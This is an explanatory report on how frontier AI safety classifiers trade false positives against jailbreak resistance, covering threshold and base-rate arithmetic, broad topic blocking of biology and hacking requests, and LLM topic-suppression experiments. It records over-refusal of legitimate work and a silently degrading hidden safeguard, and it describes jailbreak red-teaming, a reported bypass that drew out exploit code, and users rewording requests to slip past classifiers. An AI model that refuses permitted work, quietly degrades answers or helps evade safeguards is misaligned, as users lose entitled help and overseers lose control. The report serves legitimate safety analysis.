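# Broad and precise safety classifiers for frontier AI models: false positives and resistance to adversarial users

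## What a safety classifier does and how its mistakes are counted

A safety classifier is an automated system, separate from the AI model it guards, that screens users' requests, the model's answers or both to determine whether to block them. Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, use these classifiers mainly to prevent misuse that could do great damage, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Much of the knowledge in these fields is dual-use, meaning that it has both beneficial and harmful uses. A company can use topic-level blocking, which stops nearly everything on a subject such as biology, whatever the purpose. It can also build a precise filter, which is meant to stop only the harmful or high-risk part, or open the subject to people whose identity and work it has checked.

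Most people who ask about viruses or software flaws are students, patients, doctors or programmers. A few want to do harm, and they will rework a blocked request until something gets through. Blocking a whole topic may leave them fewer gaps to find, but it also turns away many people with harmless questions. Judging that tradeoff requires knowing what a classifier does with a request and how its mistakes are counted.

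### The path of a request

Claude Fable 5, a guarded model that Anthropic released in June 2026, has an input classifier that reads each request before the model starts to answer. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model takes in, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text that the user never wrote can set off a block.

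If the input passes, the model starts to answer and an output classifier follows the answer as it appears. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version that Anthropic built. Its output classifier produces a new score at every token (the word fragments in which a language model writes) and halts the answer at the first score above a set limit. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* notes that blocking a request early avoids running the main model, while an output check catches harmful answers to requests that looked innocent. Newer designs use one classifier that reads the whole exchange, or run a check that needs little compute before one that needs more.

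An answer that passes every check reaches the user. If it fails one, the system may refuse the request. A software developer calling the model then gets an empty or unfinished answer and usually a label for the policy area, such as "bio" or "cyber", according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The system may instead send the request to a less capable model, which is called fallback. The weaker model is meant to still help most people but be less useful to someone planning an attack. In October 2026, Fable's blocked biology questions went to Claude Opus 5 and its blocked questions about offensive hacking went to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's apps show a notice when fallback happens and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it.

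A single block can move a long run of later answers to a weaker model, which matters for the statistics later in this report. After a block, Anthropic's apps keep the conversation on the weaker model until the user switches back. For developers who have turned on automatic fallback, Anthropic sends later turns straight to the fallback model for about an hour, because the original model's classifier would predictably block them again.

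Other companies arrange the steps differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards adapted to what each model in the family can do. According to a summary of that card by the security vendor NeuralTrust, the system can pause an answer midway while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it resume. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of frontier developers, also lists responses that go beyond the single request, including ending the user's session, passing the exchange to a human reviewer and, in severe cases, contacting the police.

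### Why a model that refuses needs a second system

Developers already train their models to refuse dangerous requests, using examples of refusals and feedback on the models' answers. A Frontier Model Forum report says this training is not enough on its own because it changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place, so the right wording can still bring it out. A jailbreak is an input designed to get a model to answer requests its safeguards should stop. Developers can train against each new jailbreak as it appears, but the report warns that this can make a model so cautious that it declines ordinary medical questions.

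Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers greatly reduced the success rate of jailbreaks in two tests, though the size of the reduction differed. For the first test, they assembled thousands of jailbreak attempts around ten questions about chemical weapons and discarded those that failed even on a model without refusal training. Of the remaining attempts, 86% succeeded against a model that relied on refusal training alone, and fewer than 5% succeeded against one that also had an input and an output classifier. Discarding the failed attempts raised the 86% figure. The second test used a sample of prompts that people had written to beat an earlier set of classifiers. The success rate was 14% with refusal training alone, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The 14% figure is probably low because those people had changed their questions so much that the original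 meaning was often lost.

A separate classifier is also easier to change than the model behind it. Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples that a language model generates from a constitution, a set of written rules on which content is allowed and which is blocked. The chemistry rules in Sharma and colleagues' paper allow explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals, and block help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. To change what the classifier blocks, the company rewrites the rules, generates new examples and retrains the classifier, without changing the main model. When someone reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards in 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5*.

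### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A classifier outputs a score, which is roughly an estimate of how likely it is that the content is harmful. The company chooses a threshold, and the system blocks whatever scores above it. A false positive is a harmless request or answer that the classifier blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier blocks, so a recall of 90% means that one harmful item in ten gets through.

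Suppose a classifier gives a blunt request for help with a weapon a score of 0.95, a disguised version of it 0.6, and a student's question about vaccines 0.7. With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier blocks only the blunt request and misses the disguised one. With a threshold of 0.5, it blocks all three. No threshold gets all three right, because the student's question scores higher than the disguised request. When the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap like this, moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

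Each further cut in one error rate also raises the other by more. Bursztein (2018), in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, illustrates this with made-up numbers. Cutting one error rate from 0.3% to 0.2% raises the other from 0.3% to 0.42%, but cutting it again to 0.1% raises the other to 2%. His real example is Gmail's spam filter. People mind losing a legitimate email far more than deleting an advertisement, so Google accepted letting spam through 0.1% of the time to hold the rate of legitimate email marked as spam to 0.05%. Anthropic had the opposite priority with Fable 5. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, tell developers that the company tuned the safeguards "first for robustness" and that harmless technical work would sometimes trigger them.

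In practice, a company often fixes the rate of one error and minimises the other. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the pair that stopped the most jailbreaks while false positives stayed under preset ceilings. One ceiling was an extra 0.5% on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. The successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), set several designs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat and then compared how well each resisted attack. Without a limit on false positives, the comparison would mean little, because a classifier that blocks everything has perfect recall.

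Sharma and colleagues' first prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A later version, with better training and the same subject matter, refused about 1.74% and also stopped more of a sample of recorded attacks. Nobody had designed those attacks to beat the later version, so the result favors it. Still, the comparison illustrates how a better classifier can reduce both false positives and missed attacks, whereas moving a threshold reduces one but increases the other.

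Both numbers are necessary to judge a system. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's flagship model answered 99% of safe biology prompts, which sounds excellent, and refused 66% of high-risk ones, where the best systems refuse more than 90%. (These figures cover the model's own refusals as well as any blocks by classifiers.)

The false positive count also depends on what counts as harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a block on content outside the classifier's intended scope, and that scope includes dual-use work such as virology and drug design. Under this definition, blocking a vaccine researcher's legitimate question within that scope is a correct detection. The researcher would call it a false positive, and in the ordinary sense of the term it is one. This difference may explain why Anthropic's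 help page lists biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates but also advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology because so much of it triggers a block.

Some blocks on plainly harmless content are also deliberate. The classifier's boundary includes a safety margin of content that is very probably harmless but close to harmful content. Blocks inside this margin are false positives that the company has chosen to accept.

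### Why most alarms are false

The most harmful kinds of requests are rare, so most of a classifier's flags can be wrong even if it wrongly flags only a small share of harmless requests. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It catches 90 harmful requests and wrongly flags about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.09% of its flags are correct.

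If the false positive rate fell twentyfold, to 0.05%, the classifier would still raise about 5,000 false alarms alongside its 90 catches, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about nine harmless requests in every million.

Published test sets hide the problem because they contain far more harmful material than real traffic does. Artificial Analysis ran a range of classifiers on test sets including ToxicChat, where about 7% of the prompts are toxic, and XSTest, where 200 of 450 are unsafe. The imaginary classifier above would be right in about 87% of its flags on ToxicChat and about 99% on XSTest, simply because XSTest has a larger share of unsafe prompts. Recall and the false positive rate carry over somewhat better from a test to a live service, provided that the harmless questions in the test resemble the ones real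 users ask.

A flag on its own is therefore weak evidence about the person behind it. If the service in the example closed every account that set off its classifier, almost all of those accounts would belong to innocent people. Handing the request to a weaker model does much less harm when the flag is wrong, so a company can do it far more often. Whether 90 catches are worth 100,000 interruptions depends on what each catch prevents and how much harm each interruption does.

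### Three percentages for one classifier

Companies and their critics often quote very different but correct figures for the same safeguard because they use different denominators. The figure may be the share of harmless questions on a sensitive topic that the classifier blocks, the share of all traffic that it blocks, or the share of sessions with at least one block.

A hypothetical service gets a million requests a day, spread evenly over 100,000 sessions. Two per cent of the requests, or 20,000, are harmless questions about biology. The classifier blocks 30% of these, or 6,000, and no other requests. The share of sessions with a block depends on how the biology questions are distributed. They may come one at a time from people who mostly talk about other things, or from 2,000 biologists who ask ten each.

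| Measure | One biology question per session | Ten biology questions per session |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless biology questions blocked | 30% | 30% |
| All requests refused | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Sessions with at least one block | 6% | 1.9% |

In the right-hand column, the company could truthfully say that 98% of sessions run without interruption, even though about 97% of the biologists' sessions contain at least one block if the blocks occur independently. The more the blocks are concentrated in one group, the less the average over all users reflects that group's experience.

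Real classifiers show the same spread. Sharma and colleagues tested their chemical-weapons classifier on a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chat service, where it added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 conversations. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, it blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that the model refused on its own. It wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test. The rate was highest on the most technical questions, the chemistry problems in the graduate-level science set GPQA, where it wrongly blocked 26%.

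Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That month the newsletter Understanding AI, in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, reported that the question "What is protein?" had triggered a downgrade, though the model answered it normally soon afterwards. DeepLearning.AI, in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, charted how often Fable 5 fell back during independent tests and showed a rate of 100% on the benchmark ProgramBench, which, like the protein example, is compatible with a rate of less than 5% across all sessions.

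Refusal rates that look similar may not be directly comparable. Cunningham and colleagues report that their newest system refuses 0.05% of queries, and they compare this with the 0.38% from the earlier paper. The earlier figure came from a sample of conversations, each of which can contain many queries, so part of the difference may come from the unit being counted. Both figures also include correct refusals, but this makes little difference where harmful requests are very rare, because nearly every refusal is then a false positive. In a system that falls back to a weaker model after a block, later turns can go straight to that model without a new block, so the number of blocked requests understates how many answers came from the weaker model.

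### An adversary is not a random error

These rates all describe mistakes as random, with a fixed fraction of harmful requests getting through. That is fair for false positives, because ordinary users are not trying to be blocked. But someone who wants a forbidden answer can choose the input, see whether it worked and try again, so chance is a poor description of false negatives.

An adversary who can try repeatedly is more likely to get past a classifier. If the classifier misses 10% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once, and someone who tries 22 times has a chance of just over 90%. Real attempts are not independent. Bricken and colleagues warn developers that resubmitting a blocked request will only produce another block, but an adversary alters the request and learns something from each result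 about which alterations help. A classifier with 99.9% recall on a fixed set of test questions may therefore catch none of the harmful requests from someone who has found a gap in it.

The attacker learns this from features meant to help all users. The system announces a block and often names the policy area, so that an honest user knows what happened. Anthropic's help page suggests editing the message before trying again, which is sensible advice for a patient who worded a question badly. The same advice helps an attacker, but if a company withheld the information, its legitimate customers wouldn't know why their messages were blocked.

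Developers worry most about a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. The launch announcement for Fable 5 describes it as any prompt or script that lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. Sharma and colleagues explain why this concerns them more than single leaks. Someone without training who wants to carry out a complex scientific process needs detailed answers to a long series of questions and cannot check whether they are correct, so a method that works every time helps them much more than one leaked answer.

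To find such methods before others do, companies pay people to attack their systems, a practice known as red teaming. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to extract answers to ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a report. For most of the trial, participants were told which answers had passed and could then submit once more. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None of them found a way to get answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. This strong result came from the prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, a rate too high for a commercial product.

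Cunningham and colleagues report the number of serious vulnerabilities found per thousand attempts. For their newest system, they found one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. This figure measures how long people had to search, which is different from a false negative rate. Anyone who finds a working method can reuse it and share it until the company notices and retrains the classifier.

According to the launch announcement, completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, so Anthropic aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale. It charges for some blocked requests, including those in biology, to discourage mass attempts. It also keeps Fable 5's traffic for 30 days, partly to spot attacks that stretch over many requests. A single flag is almost no evidence of misuse, as the base-rate example shows, but forty flags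 from one account in an afternoon seem to be much stronger evidence. However, a virologist doing legitimate work behind a broad classifier produces much the same pattern of flags.

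## The case for blocking whole topics

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it knew that its classifiers would hinder people like that virologist. It has explained in several posts why it preferred an overly broad block to one that might leave gaps, and some outside writers have defended the choice.

### What Fable 5 blocked at launch

Two months earlier, Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic said it hoped to offer abilities of this level to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. The result was Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to the restricted group without the cybersecurity safeguards.

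The launch announcement listed classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Flagged requests fell back to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5. It also called the safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" and expected them to frustrate some users.

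Only the biology and chemistry classifier came close to topic-level blocking. Anthropic's older classifiers had stopped a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but Fable 5 handed over most requests on either subject. The company drew finer distinctions for cybersecurity. When Fable 5 returned to service in July after a suspension, Anthropic published a list of four categories of use, with examples of each. The list mentions exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and penetration testing, which is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weak points.

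| Category | Examples | Intended behaviour of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Blocks all of it |
| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Blocks it until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allows many requests but blocks a large fraction as a safety margin |
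| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, security training | Allows it, with some false positives |

### Dangerous work can pass for ordinary research

In June, Anthropic gave two reasons for no longer relying on the narrow biology filter: well-resourced groups might seek help with very risky research, and its models could now carry out real scientific tasks. Its example was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic's Mythos-class models beat sophisticated models built for protein work, without being trained for the task. The skill that improves a gene therapy could also help someone design a dangerous virus. However, Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the simplest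 viral trait to predict in this setting, so doing well on the test does not show that a model could design such a virus.

A planning exercise in the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, gives more direct evidence of what a malicious team might gain (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Two-person teams used Mythos 5 to develop biological strategies and the protocols for carrying them out. Two of the three teams of generalist biologists beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and the teams finished in 16 hours. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only six teams and the time without AI was an estimate. Still, the result suggests that a lack of specialist knowledge holds people back less than it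 used to, which makes a narrow list of forbidden questions harder to defend.

A filter that tries to separate good biology from bad also has to judge purpose, and Anthropic argues in its August post that this is often difficult. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone planning harm can present dangerous steps as this kind of work, and the most sophisticated adversaries know how to do so. Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which found that several states probably run offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

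A classifier that blocks a whole topic does not have to judge the user's purpose. A request for help growing a virus can come with any cover story, but a classifier that only has to recognise virology can ignore it. Adversaries can still try to disguise the subject, but what users say about who they are and why they are asking matters much less.

The same difficulty arises with hacking. A penetration tester and a criminal take many of the same steps, and the difference is who is doing the work and whether the system's owner has agreed to it. A classifier cannot establish either from the text of a request, so Anthropic put most of a penetration tester's daily work into a blocked category.

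### The cost of a miss and the cost of waiting

Anthropic says that it accepted a high number of false positives because misuse of Fable 5 in a field like biology "could potentially be catastrophic". By this reasoning, if missing a harmful request would do a million times as much damage as a needless fallback, blocking is worthwhile whenever a request has more than about one chance in a million of being harmful. A company that believes this will knowingly block requests that are almost certainly innocent. Anthropic also points out that people who could make money from cyberattacks have good reason to put effort into getting past the safeguards.

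Fallback to a weaker model strengthens the argument because it makes each false positive less harmful. A biologist whose question triggered the classifier in June still got an answer from Opus 4.8, which until that day had been the best model Anthropic offered the public. The biologist lost only the difference between that answer and Fable's, but so did an adversary whose request was blocked. This kind of block does the most good where Fable is far more dangerous than Opus and only a little more useful to honest people. In a dual-use field, however, a large increase in danger tends to come with a large increase in usefulness.

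Anthropic's other reason was time, because refining a classifier takes repeated rounds of retraining and testing. Anthropic says that in the month before the launch it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on safeguards, but it still launched with a biology classifier that it knew was too broad. In its August post, Anthropic estimated that refining the classifier first would have delayed the launch by "weeks or months". The narrower biology classifier arrived 59 days after the launch, although the model was offline for nearly three weeks of that time.

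In the meantime, programmers, analysts and other users had a stronger model, and biologists kept the one they already had. Mowshowitz thinks many complaints start from the wrong comparison. He argues that Anthropic was never going to offer the public an unguarded Mythos, so for someone who falls back to Opus 5% of the time, the realistic alternative was using Opus for every request.

This works well for the average user but less well for a biologist, who may fall back on nearly every question and for whom the launch changed little. The argument from time can also justify a crude classifier in June much more easily than the same classifier in December. Anthropic itself described the near-total block on biology as "for the time being".

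### Where the block should stop

The argument from catastrophe needs some limit, because a large enough possible loss would justify blocking any request that mentions a cell. Anthropic illustrates its limit with a diagram, drawn for cybersecurity in June and for biology in August. The biology version arranges all requests along a line, with clearly harmless ones on the left, then a safety margin, then dual-use content, and clearly harmful content on the far right. The classifier blocks everything to the right of a boundary on this line, and those requests go to the weaker model.

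Anthropic deliberately places the boundary inside the light green area. When Fable 5 launched, the boundary was far to the left, so the classifier blocked many requests that were almost certainly innocent. The August revision moved it to the right and let many of these through, while the orange and red content stayed blocked.

Breadth therefore comes from two separate decisions. The company blocks dual-use work because it judges that the public should not yet have a certain ability, and a more accurate classifier would not change that judgement. The safety margin allows for the classifier's mistakes, so the company can shrink it as the classifier improves.

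The June version of the diagram also shows what happens when someone gets past the classifier. Anthropic says many jailbreaks are narrow, meaning they unlock only one specific behaviour. If the boundary is well to the left of the dangerous content, someone who finds a small gap reaches only the margin between the two. A more serious jailbreak reaches one harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak reaches a whole class of them. On this view, the margin means that many of the jailbreaks people find will be of little use to an attacker.

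Anthropic applied this reasoning to the report that led to the suspension of Fable 5. Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way to get the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of the report and on June 12 imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. It then ran the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only gotten the model to do routine defensive work that the safeguards block as a precaution.

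The comparison with weaker models supports that conclusion, though Anthropic was judging its own safeguard. The new classifier stopped the technique but flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

The diagram is illustrative and has no scale or data. It orders requests by how harmful they are, but a classifier can only rank them by how harmful they look. A well-disguised dangerous request may therefore get past the whole margin, and the diagram doesn't show how often that happens.

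### Visible and hidden safeguards

Fable 5 also launched with restrictions on requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Anthropic said it was concerned that recent models can speed up the development of their successors. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but it wanted a safeguard that would also stop the developers most willing to break those terms.

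These safeguards operated without notifying users or switching to a fallback. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, because Anthropic would alter the request, adjust the model's internal activity while it wrote, or apply a small amount of extra training. In a system card passage reproduced by Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, Anthropic estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

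The reaction was hostile, and Understanding AI collected some of the responses. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling" and argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is misaligned by definition. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Other critics feared that academics could no longer trust their measurements of the model or use it for public-interest research. Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers to slow down work that conflicts with its maker's goals. Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, objected to the restriction itself. He argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow down self-improving AI, it should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it, since the reverse would advance the frontier and concentrate power.

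Anthropic backed down the next evening. It apologised and told Wired, "We made the wrong tradeoff." From then on, flagged requests about frontier model development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged requests about biology and hacking already did.

The company's explanation to developers is the clearest account of why visible safeguards have to be broader. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," it wrote, and making them robust takes time. It had hidden the safeguards so that they could be narrower and produce very few false positives. Now that they were visible, keeping them resistant to jailbreaks would "unfortunately mean more false positives" while it improved the classifiers.

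When blocks are visible, an attacker can vary a request to find where the boundary is, then look for dangerous content just outside it. If the blocked area is narrow, that content may be very close. When the safeguard is hidden, the attacker gets a disappointing answer and cannot easily tell whether the safeguard caused it or the model did poorly. Mowshowitz makes this argument too, and quotes two users who said, perhaps jokingly, that they had already started changing their vocabulary to keep Fable 5 working on their machine learning projects.

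He still thinks that hiding the safeguards was wrong. Far more people will worry about secret interference than will experience it, and once they know it is possible, any odd answer looks like sabotage. In his view, a visible safeguard that triggers ten times as often would disrupt less, because the worst outcome is an openly labelled answer from Opus. Users also can't report a mistaken block they don't know about, so nobody outside the company could have tested the claim that there were very few false positives.

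The feared increase in false positives may have been small or short-lived. Anthropic's help page describes the blocked requests in this area as "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks" and places the category among those with its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. It gives no figures from before and after the change, so it is unknown whether, or by how much, making the safeguard visible increased false positives. The biology and cybersecurity blocks were visible from the start, so they always had to withstand probing.

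### Defenders outside Anthropic

Outside tests at launch supported the claim that Fable 5 was hard to misuse. People searching for universal jailbreaks in a public reward scheme found none in more than 1,000 hours. An external partner of Anthropic sent single requests for help with planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The UK government's AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test. The US Commerce Department's testing centre later examined the versions of the safeguards from before and after the Amazon report and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

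Anthropic's announcement compares Fable 5 with other models, though, not with the same model behind a narrower classifier, so the results cannot separate the effect of breadth from that of better training or design.

Several of the people who criticized the hidden safeguards accepted the visible ones. Mowshowitz reports that Ball considered the visible restrictions crude but basically necessary for now, and Mowshowitz agrees. Willison had written in April that restricting Mythos to security researchers sounded necessary to him, though he was judging access to the model, not classifiers. Understanding AI found Anthropic's caution understandable, since the model would otherwise have the same hacking abilities as Mythos.

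Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's priority of avoiding false negatives against opponents who can try almost without limit, but he thinks the company has blocked more than this requires. He describes the range of blocked biology questions as sometimes comical, and he wants Anthropic to reduce the share of requests that fall back from around 5% to 1% and then to 0.1%.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI block now

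Anthropic has since narrowed the cybersecurity block. With Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, it began to let the public model search for software flaws. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists penetration testing, writing exploits and searching compiled programs for flaws among the tasks that still go to an Opus model. Anthropic expected about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards in its coding tool. Part of that reduction comes from allowing work that it used to block on purpose, so the figure does not measure how much more accurate the classifier became.

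Biology remains the most broadly blocked topic. Questions about life sciences research and development still go to Opus, and Anthropic's help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 lists virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design among the affected fields. The page describes the safeguards as "intentionally broad" and also lists distillation and a narrow set of tasks in frontier model development.

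Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the public model keeps strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and that organisations with beneficial uses in either field can apply for Mythos 5.2. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams also have to apply for advanced hacking abilities on Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5.

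OpenAI set similar limits on cybersecurity work when it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its risk framework. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the standard version reviews code for security and helps to patch it. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that it refuses more advanced work, such as writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI planned to open that work to a group of testers first and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the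 company acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some legitimate work by businesses and government agencies to fix their own weaknesses, a drawback much like the one Anthropic had accepted.

OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users its systems have flagged as potentially high risk, so that other users face a narrower block. How well this works depends on how accurate the flags are, and most of them may be wrong when misuse is rare.

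## The pink elephant intuition about suppressing a topic

Telling someone not to think of a pink elephant is said to make them think of one. This suggests two ideas about AI safeguards. If forbidding a subject keeps it active inside a model, a company has reason to put its check outside the model. If "nothing about elephants" is easier to write and enforce than "nothing about pink elephants", a company has reason to block the whole topic. The two ideas need separate tests because evidence about where to put a check doesn't establish how much it should cover.

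### The white bear experiments

The experiments behind the saying used a white bear. Harvard University's *Thought Suppression* traces the example to Dostoevsky's *Winter Notes on Summer Impressions* of 1863. Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987), in *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, asked 34 students to speak their thoughts into a tape recorder for five minutes at a time. The students tried not to think of a white bear in one period and tried to think of one in another, ringing a bell whenever the bear came to mind. Half of them suppressed the thought first.

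Students reported thinking of the bear about 7 times while suppressing the thought and about 19 times while trying to think of it, so suppression partly worked. But when the students who had begun by suppressing the thought were then asked to think of the bear, they reported it about 22 times, compared with 16 for those who had thought of it from the start. In a second experiment the gap was wider, 34 to 15. Students in another group in that experiment were told to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind, and they later reported the bear 21 times.

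Wegner and colleagues suggest that being told not to think of a white bear gives people nothing in particular to think about instead, so they try one distraction after another, and each becomes a reminder of the bear. According to a later theory, explained in Simply Psychology's *Ironic Process Theory*, part of the mind also keeps checking for the unwanted thought and has to bring it to mind to do so.

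The evidence only partly supports the saying. In *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, a 2020 meta-analysis of 31 studies, Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis found that a suppressed thought reliably rebounded after people stopped suppressing it. People who were still suppressing a thought had it more often than people concentrating on it, but only under extra mental load. An earlier meta-analysis, which shares the main title *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression* with the 1987 paper, found a small to moderate rebound.

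Wegner and colleagues also compared suppressing the bear with deliberately thinking of it, but had no group to whom the bear was never mentioned. That omission matters for AI because a company can leave a dangerous subject out of a model's instructions altogether. Several experiments on language models include such a condition.

### Telling a language model to avoid a subject

In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (February 2024), Castricato, Lile and colleagues tested models instructed to avoid one subject and discuss a related one instead. Their example is a chatbot for applicants to British universities that must not discuss American ones. They generated 162,000 conversations that led towards a forbidden subject and held some back for testing. GPT-4 judged whether each model's final reply mentioned the subject.

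| Model | Mentions with no instruction | Mentions when told to avoid the subject |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |
| OpenHermes 7B after extra training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B after extra training | 34% | 15% |

Only the smallest model mentioned the subject more often when told to avoid it, by 3 percentage points with a reported uncertainty of 1.3. The larger OpenHermes model showed no benefit from the instruction. When a user asked directly about the forbidden subject, these two models sometimes answered in full and then apologised that they were not allowed to discuss it.

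For the extra training, a language model wrote conversations that ended by breaking the rule, then criticised the last reply in each and rewrote it without the forbidden subject. Castricato and colleagues trained the OpenHermes models to make the rewritten reply more likely than the original. The forbidden subject changed from one conversation to the next, and the test used subject pairs that were not in the training data, so the models had learned to follow this kind of instruction in general. Without an instruction, they brought up the subject as often as before. Even after training, about one reply in six still mentioned the forbidden subject in test conversations built to draw it out.

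A model can also become more likely to use a forbidden word without writing it. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, November 2025) measured the probability that nine open models gave to a forbidden word. Each of the 5,000 prompts named a topic, forbade one word and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of filler. For example, one prompt asked for a text about farm animals that didn't mention sheep, then continued with filler about cows and pigs. The paper compared the word's probability at each filler length with its probability after the longest fillers, when the instruction should have lost most of its effect.

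In eight of the nine models, the forbidden word was clearly more likely soon after the instruction than at that baseline. This increase fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of filler lengths. In GPT-NeoX-20B, the increase averaged 3 to 4 bits, depending on the type of filler, which makes the word roughly 8 to 17 times as likely. The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, a newer model of about the same size, where the increase averaged at most 0.15 bits, which makes the word about 11% more likely.

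Mann and colleagues also switched off Llama 3 8B's attention heads one at a time. These are the components that carry information between words. About 27% of the heads had been raising the forbidden word's probability and 30% had been lowering it, so the instruction seems to both promote and suppress the word.

This baseline makes the result hard to interpret because even the longest prompts contain the forbidden word, just much further back. The increase may therefore come from the word's recent mention, and a prompt that asked for sheep might produce the same increase.

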